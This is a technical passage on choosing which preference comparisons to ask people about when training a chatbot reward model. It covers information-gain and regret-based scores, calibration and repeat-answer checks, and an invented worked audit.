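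Ellis and colleagues tested this on cases where a reward learned in one setting has to work in another. In one experiment, the program learned a reward from answers to questions about a robot arm feeding a patient, and that reward then had to work for a different make of arm. In another, it learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum, then applied it to a philosophy forum. Choosing questions by their scores led to better rewards for the new setting than choosing by the EIG, by up to 85%. All the answers were simulated, with noise set so that about 95% matched the true reward. The new scores also used examples from the target setting, which the EIG did not. The experiments show that this extra information helps, but not whether their formula is the best way to use it.

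Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) uses it while staying closer to the original score. It measures how much the answer to a query would reveal about the answer to another comparison, drawn at random from those that matter to the project. Suppose the chatbot will sometimes write its answers after all, so that a share q of the relevant comparisons concern bullet points and the rest concern citations. If the two halves of the posterior predict 0.9 and 0.1 on each of these, the EPIG is 0.222q for the bullet-point question and 0.052(1 − q) for the citation question. The program chooses the citation question only if q is below 19%.

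EPIG therefore depends on how often an issue comes up, not on how much harm a mistake would do. If 1% of the relevant comparisons concern citations, the bullet-point question scores about 420 times higher than the citation question. This ranking is poor if one invented citation does more damage than a thousand unwanted bullet points.

One way to include the harm is to measure regret, the reward lost by optimizing for the wrong reward model. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Wilde and colleagues that looks for two reward models with a high value of

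P(r) × P(r′) × (regret if r is right but the robot follows r′ + regret if r′ is right but the robot follows r)

The person then compares the best trajectory under r with the best under r′. If a disagreement splits the posterior 95–5, the product of the probabilities is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for an even split. The method chooses the 95–5 disagreement over the even one if its regret is more than 5.3 times as large. It can therefore prioritise an unlikely but harmful mistake. But it has to find the best trajectory for every reward model it considers, which can take a lot of computation.

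*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that finds the two plausibly best policies (ways of behaving) whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. The program then asks the question that would reveal most about that difference. In the paper's illustration, a robot with time for only four moves collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. One policy collects a cherry and an apple, the other a cherry and some corn, and neither can reach the pear. If the person's ratings of the four foods are independent and each has a variance of 1, a question about any of them has the same EIG. The difference in total reward between the policies has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple or the corn reduces it to 1, while a rating of the cherry or the pear leaves it at 2. The robot can therefore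 choose the better policy after asking about the apple and the corn, instead of all four foods.

One group of researchers considered measuring information about which policy is best, but rejected this partly because it would waste questions on telling apart policies that are almost equally good. In simulated driving and control tasks, their method did as well as or better than earlier methods, with significantly fewer questions.

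For a language model, finding the best policy under each sampled reward model would require a separate fine-tuning run. It takes much less compute to generate a fixed set of responses to typical prompts and check which response each reward model scores highest. Questions would then matter only if their answers could change the chosen responses. This works only if the set includes the behaviour at issue. For example, if none of the responses contains an invented citation, citations will have no effect on the score.

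Behaviour-directed scores depend on the sampled reward models and the assumed model of how people answer, so they can give too little weight to a minority view for the same reasons as the EIG. Sampling can also add a new bias. If the program draws r and r′ from the same five models and can pick the same model twice, a fifth of the pairs agree automatically, so a true agreement of 0.50 is estimated as 0.60. Excluding these pairs avoids the bias.

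### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these trials compared a practical score with a much more accurate version of itself, which is what it would take to measure the harm done by approximation error. One could do this with a frozen language model and a small linear head, for which a long Markov chain can draw thousands of reward models from a nearly exact posterior. Every learner would start with the same answers, select from the same pool, and finish by training the same kind of reward model on the data it had collected. Only the selection rule would differ:

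| Selection rule | What a comparison with it would show |
|---|---|
| Random | Whether selection helps at all |
| Practical EIG, such as five heads | How well the usual estimate works |
| Reference EIG from the long chain | How much approximation error costs |
| Reference score directed at behaviour | How much the choice of target matters |
| Greedy choice using recorded answers | How much room the pool leaves |

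If the reference EIG beats random selection and the practical version doesn't, the practical version fails because its estimates are poor. If only the behaviour-directed score beats random selection, the EIG targets the wrong quantity.

Gleave and Irving suggested the last rule, which looks up the recorded answers and repeatedly adds the comparison that most improves accuracy on held-out data. No real learner could do this, but the result gives a rough idea of the best possible performance. If this rule barely beats random selection, choosing comparisons carefully from this pool can gain little. Choosing 100 comparisons from a pool of 1,000 takes about 95,000 refits, which is feasible for a small head. The final test needs separate data because the rule will overfit to the held-out data it uses to choose comparisons.

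The experiment would need more than three or five runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 1-point difference 80% of the time takes about 35 runs per rule. Using the same starting answers and test data for every rule removes much of this variation from the comparison. If the rules' results had a correlation of 0.7, 11 runs per rule would be enough.

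Running each experiment twice, once with simulated answers and once with human answers, would also test the answer model. In simulation, the experimenter can set β and give the learner the correct value. If the reference EIG beats random selection in simulation but not with people, the likely cause is the learner's assumption about how people answer, and an accurate posterior over rewards can't correct that assumption.

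## Detecting misdirected queries in a running project

An experiment like that takes dozens of complete runs, but a project already collecting answers has only one. The team can still check its scores, starting with calculations that take minutes and need no new answers. Few of these checks have published tests in preference learning. Some have been tested in other fields, and the rest are proposals based on how the scores work.

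### Checks that need no new answers

The quickest check is to compare each query's plug-in and leave-one-out scores. *BALD and BED* proposes using the gap between them to judge whether M, the number of sampled models, is large enough, though the post explains only the reasoning and reports no experiment. When the models disagree mildly, the leave-one-out score should be about (M/(M − 1))² times the plug-in score, which is 1.56 times for five models, 1.23 for ten and 1.04 for fifty. A much higher ratio means that one or two models largely determine the score. In the earlier example with four models at 0.99 and a fifth at 0.01, the ratio is 2.4. The remedy is to score such queries with more models. The check also misses any query on which all the sampled models wrongly agree.

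A large gap doesn't necessarily change the order of the queries. To test the order, one can score the pool with two separate sets of M models, count the queries that appear in both top-100 lists, and measure how far the first list's average score falls when the second set scores it. In the earlier pool, 9,000 queries have accurate scores and 1,000 slightly worse ones have noisy scores. If the errors are independent, the two lists would share only about nine queries. The first list would average 0.076 nats with the models that selected it and 0.051 with the new ones, which is below the pool's average of 0.059. A fall like this clearly indicates that the learner is selecting overestimates.

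A low overlap can overstate the harm. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.9, their top 1% lists share only 54% of queries, but choosing among equally good queries loses nothing. The fall in the average score of the chosen queries measures the harm better.

The two sets of models should be separate. If a project doubles M by adding new models to the old ones, the sampling errors before and after have a correlation of about 0.71, so the lists look more stable than they should. For an ensemble, this means training new members from different random seeds, though new heads on the same frozen language model will still agree about any trait that its embedding leaves out. This stability test is a proposal based on reasoning.

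The bootstrap, which Dinkel and colleagues tested on engineering experiments, estimates how often the leading query would outscore each rival. For a plug-in score, the program can repeatedly redraw the M models with replacement and rescore both queries each time. Suppose one of five models disagrees with the rest, and each is certain of its prediction. A third of the redrawn sets leave that model out, which reduces the query's score from 0.500 nats to zero. A rival with a steady score of 0.2 therefore scores higher a third of the time. In a large pool, the leader may have hundreds of near-equals and rarely outscore them all, so the average loss in score is also worth reporting. If all five original models agree on a query, every redrawn set will agree too, so the bootstrap will show no variation in that query's score.

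The last of these checks compares the selected queries with the pool by topic, response length, similarity and predicted margin. If a group makes up 2% of the pool, 400 random queries would include about eight from it, and the chance of including none is 0.03%. *DEUCE* (2025) calls the neglect of a whole class or cluster the "missed cluster effect" and credits Schütze and colleagues with recognising it in text classification in 2006. *AnchorAL* (2024) describes how this can happen when the first labelled examples of a rare class all come from one cluster. The learner is then uncertain only near those examples and may use up its budget before it finds the class's other clusters.

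Maps of the selected queries can make misdirection easy to see. On one synthetic dataset in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016), most of the active methods sampled mainly from two large clusters in the middle and missed the smaller ones. Random selection did far better there than all but one of the active methods. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) instead plots the share of clusters sampled against the number of labels, a plot that is easy to add to a running project.

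The other comparisons point to different errors:

- If most selected pairs are near-ties on which the reward models agree, the score is probably leaving out human noise.
- If most have a nearly certain answer, the learner may be ranking by the variance of the reward gap.
- If many selected pairs are close to each other in the embedding, the batch is probably counting the same information twice.
- If the two responses in a selected pair usually differ greatly in length, the learner may be spending most of its questions on length.

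A skew isn't always a fault, since a good learner should stop querying topics it has settled. Some of the groups in the comparison should come from people or another model, because clusters computed from the reward model's own embedding can't separate responses that the embedding doesn't distinguish.

### Checks with a simulated person

A project can test its whole loop by replacing the person with a program that answers from a known reward. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated person answered questions in a human–robot task. Random selection took about 958 queries to reduce the preference error to 10%, and selection by mutual information took 563. A third rule, which looks ahead for pairs near the true preference boundary, took 413. If a project's own rule can't beat random selection in a test like this, it is unlikely to do so with people.

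With the lookahead rule, a linear reward model in the same study never reached the 10% threshold, because the simulated person's reward was nonlinear. Rehearsing only with linear rewards can't reveal this problem, so a rehearsal should also include some rewards that the project's reward model can't represent.

To measure the harm done by sampling error, the program can score the pool again with a very large sample, such as 10,000 reward models, and treat those scores as the reference. The information lost by a choice is

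loss = reference EIG of the best query − reference EIG of the chosen query

In the earlier choice between query A, worth 0.199 nats, and query B, worth 0.160, a learner with five models loses an average of 0.028 nats per choice, or 14% of query A's value. With 100 models, it loses 0.010. Dinkel and colleagues counted how often each method found the best experiment, but the average loss is more useful for a large pool, where a query almost as good as the best one is good enough.

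If both samples come from the same approximate posterior, this comparison can't reveal that the posterior is wrong. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests the posterior itself. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) draw a "true" parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, compute the posterior and rank the true parameter among the posterior samples. One simulation is not enough, because a correct posterior will sometimes miss the true parameter and a posterior that is far too wide will usually cover it.

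The original method tests the computation across everything the prior allows, whereas a running project cares about the answers it already has. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapted the method to that case. For a preference learner, the steps would be:

1. Draw a reward model from the current posterior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate its answers to some further queries, such as 100.
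3. Compute the posterior again from the real and simulated answers together, and draw L reward models from it.
4. Count how many of the L models give a lower value than the truth for a chosen quantity, such as the reward gap on one fixed comparison.

After many repetitions, every rank from 0 to L should be about equally common. A U-shaped histogram means the posterior is too narrow on average, a hump in the middle means it is too wide, and a slope means its values are systematically too high or too low. If the computed standard deviation is half what it should be, 52% of the ranks fall in the lowest and highest tenths instead of 20%. With an ensemble of five, the truth should fall outside the range of the five members in a third of the simulations. Talts and colleagues found that about 20 simulations per bar of the histogram work well, so ten bars require 200 new fits, which is practical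 for a small head but not for a large network.

The choice of quantity to rank affects what SBC can detect. Suppose a faulty program ignores the answers and returns samples from the prior. The original method also draws the true reward model from the prior, so the ranks of its reward gaps among the samples are spread evenly and the program passes. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, recommend also ranking by the likelihood, the probability that each sample assigns to all the answers. The answers are usually more likely under the true reward model that generated them than under a random draw from the prior, so the true model's ranks cluster at the top and expose the fault.

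Säilynoja and colleagues show why it matters to include the data already collected. In a model with 50 groups of five observations each, the original check found no problem even after many simulations, because the computation failed only in a small part of the prior. The new check detected the failure when the posterior lay in that part. In another case, the original check reported problems that disappeared once the model was conditioned on the observed data. Applying the method to reward gaps is a reasoned extension of these tests.

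Simulation-based calibration doesn't test whether real people answer as the model assumes, as Modrák and colleagues point out. A learner can also pass the check with no information about a trait. If the posterior samples don't differ on invented citations, the simulated people drawn from them won't either.

### Checks on real answers

For each real answer, the program should record the probability it gave that answer beforehand. The surprise is −ln p(answer). If the predictions are right, the average surprise will be close to the average predicted entropy. A higher average means the learner is overconfident, either because its posterior is too narrow or because it assumes too high a β, while a lower average means it is underconfident. This check needs a few hundred answers because a single answer can't show whether a 70% prediction was right. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and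 Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts in general.

The learner chose each query in light of earlier answers, which rules out tests that assume independent predictions. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, describe a test by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid that allows for this dependence. Applied to surprise, it gives

z = Σ (surprise − predicted entropy) / √( Σ p(1 − p) [ln(p/(1 − p))]² )

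where p is the predicted probability of answer A. If the learner's predictions are right, z is approximately normal with a standard deviation of one, so a value above 2 or below −2 is a warning. Lai and colleagues also give a standard error for the difference in average score between two forecasters. A project can use it to compare its current β with a lower one on the same answers.

However, when p is 0.5, the surprise and the predicted entropy are both 0.693 nats whichever answer the person gives, so the query adds nothing to the test. This is a serious weakness, because a learner that selects by information gain often asks questions on which its reward models split evenly. A person could answer all of these questions by tossing a coin, and the test would not detect it. The calibration measure in *RewardUQ* has the same weakness.

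The predicted EIG should also match the average drop in the posterior's entropy after an answer, although a single answer can increase the entropy. In the earlier example, the surprising answer raises a minority's share of the posterior from 5% to 32%. It has a 14% chance of occurring and increases the entropy by 0.43 nats. The other answer reduces the entropy by 0.16 nats, and the average reduction is 0.080 nats, which is the EIG.

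This comparison can't detect every error either. When the posterior is evenly split between 0.9 and 0.1, the realised gain is 0.368 nats whatever the person says, because the learner measures it with its own posterior. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, avoid this circularity by judging the gain against the true model. The result can be negative, when the experiment moved the learner away from the truth.

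The difference can be large, as in the earlier close call, where the learner assumes β = 3 and the real value is 0.5. The learner predicts a gain of 0.50 nats, and its entropy falls by that amount after either answer. But the log probability it assigns to the true model falls by 0.49 nats on average, because it becomes 95% sure of a model that is right only 62% of the time.

Nobody knows the true reward in a real project, but new answers can partly take its place. One proposal is to keep a fixed set of randomly chosen comparisons out of training and measure the average surprise on them before and after each batch, since a single answer usually changes the average too little to measure. EPIG from the previous section, computed for these comparisons, predicts how far the surprise should fall. If the predicted gains are high but the surprise hardly falls, the answer model may be wrong, or the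 learner may be asking about traits that rarely matter.

### Questions the learner did not choose

The checks on real answers cover only questions that people have answered. If the learner never asks about citations, the checks never test its predictions about them. Good results on other questions are little reassurance, because skewed questions can distort a reward model of the wrong form. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) also gives an example of this. Catanach and Das warn that a learner with the wrong model may keep running similar experiments and collect a poor dataset.

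*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies predictions that are wrong but highly confident. A model can't identify these errors by itself, so finding them requires outside labels. For a preference learner, this means choosing some questions by a rule that ignores the estimated information gain.

A random sample of the pool is the simplest choice, but it finds rare groups slowly. If a group makes up 2% of the pool, 500 random labels yield ten from it on average. The chance of getting at least ten is only slightly over half, and raising it to 95% takes about 780 labels. Ten answers are enough to expose a gross error. If the learner is right to be 95% confident in each prediction, the chance that four or more of the ten answers contradict its predictions is only 0.1%. Ten answers are too few, however, to distinguish 80% accuracy from 90%.

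When the group is known in advance, a stratified slice needs far fewer labels, because the project can draw ten comparisons directly from it. Lakkaraju and colleagues divide the data by both the similarity of the items and the model's confidence, then look for errors across the parts. A project could do the same with its unasked comparisons and include the parts where the learner is most confident, which the learner never selects by information gain. The project still needs some purely random questions to find groups that nobody thought to define.

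Lawyers who use active learning to find relevant documents in large collections face a similar problem in estimating how many it missed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The equivalent here is the share of unasked comparisons on which the learner is confident and wrong. If a random sample of 300 unasked comparisons contains no such error, the share is probably below 1%. One contradictory answer may just be human noise, so it is worth asking that question again before counting it as an error.

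Lewis and colleagues also show that checking the same sample repeatedly creates a bias. In their example, every document in a large collection is relevant, and the review stops once it has found half of a random sample. With a sample of ten, the review stops after finding only 45% of the collection on average, because it stops at the first favourable result. A preference project that tests the same slice after every batch and stops when the error looks low enough will likewise underestimate its error. It should use a new slice for the final decision, and it can add the old one to the training data, but only after recording the predictions.

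### Asking the same question twice

Asking people the same question twice directly measures the noise in their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal memories. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

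If someone independently chooses a response with probability q each time, they make the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². If all the questions are equally hard, 68% agreement therefore corresponds to a q of 0.8. This estimate slightly overstates the noise, because participants could also answer "about the same", which didn't count as preferring the same response.

The learner can predict the same figure from its reward models:

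predicted agreement = 1 − 2 × average over reward models of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

With this formula, repeats can check evenly split queries, where the surprise test fails. If half the models give answer A a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, every model predicts consistent answers, and the predicted agreement between repeats is 82%. If every model gives A a probability of 0.5, the predicted agreement is 50%. Repeats therefore test the part of the EIG that differs between these two queries, which is the person's own noise.

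Repeated queries can also reveal a wrong β. On pairs with a reward gap of 1, a learner that assumes β = 3 predicts that a person will make the same choice twice 91% of the time, but a person with β = 0.5 would do so only 53% of the time. About 90 repeats measure this agreement rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is more than precise enough to detect an error this large. Comparing observed with predicted agreement is a proposal based on reasoning.

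If a query is repeated too soon, people may remember their first answer and look more consistent than they are. Swapping the order of the two responses in the repeat also shows whether position affects the choice. High agreement doesn't prove that the answers reflect everything a person cares about, because someone who always overlooks invented citations will give the same answer every time.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to check who is inconsistent as well as how often. The paper examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which the same people rated similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave an identical exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, the less consistent people rated prompts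 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adjusting β can't correct for this, because the less consistent people also differ in their average opinion. Most preference datasets contain no repeats, and the paper suggests adding a small set of them.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company is training a reward model for a chatbot and has a pool of 50,000 comparisons, 2% of which involve citations. The reward model is a linear head on a frozen language model, with a Gaussian posterior, and the learner scores the pool using ten draws from that posterior. A careful team answered the first 3,500 of the 4,000 queries so far, and a new team answered the last 500.

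The engineers first check the scores of the top 100 queries. The leave-one-out score is typically 1.9 times the plug-in score, whereas mild disagreement would give 1.23. These queries average 0.150 nats, but only 0.080 when rescored with ten new draws. The engineers increase the sample to 50 draws, and the two averages become 0.115 and 0.105. The top query now scores higher than the runner-up in only 58% of bootstrap samples, but picking the wrong one would lose just 0.002 nats on average, so they don't try to fix this. They also find that the learner has asked 3 questions about citations, compared with about 80 expected under random selection.

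They then run the loop with simulated people and a reference sample of 10,000 reward models. The best available query is worth 0.140 nats on average. With ten draws, the learner picked queries worth 0.095 nats. With 50, it picks queries worth 0.130, so the larger sample recovers most of the loss. They also run posterior SBC with 200 simulations. The lowest and highest tenths of the histogram together contain 43 ranks, close to the expected 40. The Gaussian is therefore adequate if the answer model and the embedding are right.

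The real answers show a different problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner gave its favourite a 70% chance in each of the last 500 queries, and the favourite won 62% of the time. The average surprise is then 0.679 nats against a predicted entropy of 0.611, and z is 3.9. The first 3,500 answers show no such difference, which suggests that the new team is noisier than the learner assumes.

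The company now pays the new team to answer 500 random comparisons from the rest of the pool and to repeat 150 of them a week later. The learner predicts that the team will make the same choice on 80% of the repeated comparisons, but it does so on only 66%. If the pairs are all about equally hard, the new team's β should be about 0.62 times the assumed value. With that correction, the 70% predictions become about 63%, close to the 62% observed. The engineers fit a separate β for each team.

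The random slice includes 11 comparisons about citations. For each one, the learner gave one response a 90% chance of being preferred, or about 80% after the correction, yet people chose the other response in 8 of the 11. If the 80% estimate were correct, 8 or more misses in 11 would happen about once in 4,000 times, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

Either the learner's queries included too few citation comparisons, or its frozen embedding lacks the information needed to predict the answers. To find out which, the engineers collect answers to 80 more citation comparisons, retrain the head on 40 and test it on the rest. It predicts 21 of the 40 test answers correctly, barely better than guessing. When they also train adapters in the language model on the same 40 training answers, it predicts 33 correctly. The embedding was therefore the main problem. More draws from the posterior wouldn't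 have solved it, and neither would more citation questions with the same frozen model. If retraining the head alone had worked, reserving some questions for citations would have been enough.

The audit took 730 new answers, about 15% of the new total, and most of them can go into the training data afterwards. The table extends its reasoning to other symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Basis for the check |
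|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score is far above (M/(M − 1))² times the plug-in score | One or two models determine the score | Score these queries with more models | Published proposal |
| Top scores fall sharply with new models | The learner selects overestimates | Use more models and rescore the top candidates | Reasoned proposal |
| Leader often loses in bootstrap samples, by a margin that matters | Too few models to separate the best queries | Keep sampling for the close rivals | Tested on engineering experiments |
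| A group is almost absent from the selected queries | Settled topic, missed minority view or missing trait | Ask at least ten questions from the group | Used in classification studies |
| Selected pairs are mostly near-ties or near-duplicates | Score leaves out human noise, or the batch counts information twice | Use the full EIG and a joint or diversity-aware batch score | Reasoned proposal |
| Choices lose much information against a large reference sample | Too few models | Increase M until the loss is small | Reference scores tested on engineering experiments; average loss proposed |
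| SBC histogram is U-shaped | Posterior too narrow | Use a better posterior approximation | Tested on other statistical models |
| SBC histogram has a central hump | Posterior too wide | Use a better posterior approximation | Tested on other statistical models |
| Surprise exceeds predicted entropy | Posterior too narrow or β too high | Use SBC and repeats to tell which, then correct it | Published theory for forecasts; use here proposed |
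| High predicted gains bring little improvement on random questions | Wrong answer model, or questions about traits that rarely matter | Test β with repeats, or use a behaviour-directed score | Reasoned proposal |
| Confident errors appear in the random slice | Neglected group, or trait missing from the embedding | Collect answers from the group; if the head can't learn from them, train more of the network | Random samples tested in document review; use here proposed |
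| People repeat their choices less often than predicted | β too high, perhaps for only some people | Fit β separately for each person or team | Repeats tested with people; comparison with predictions proposed |
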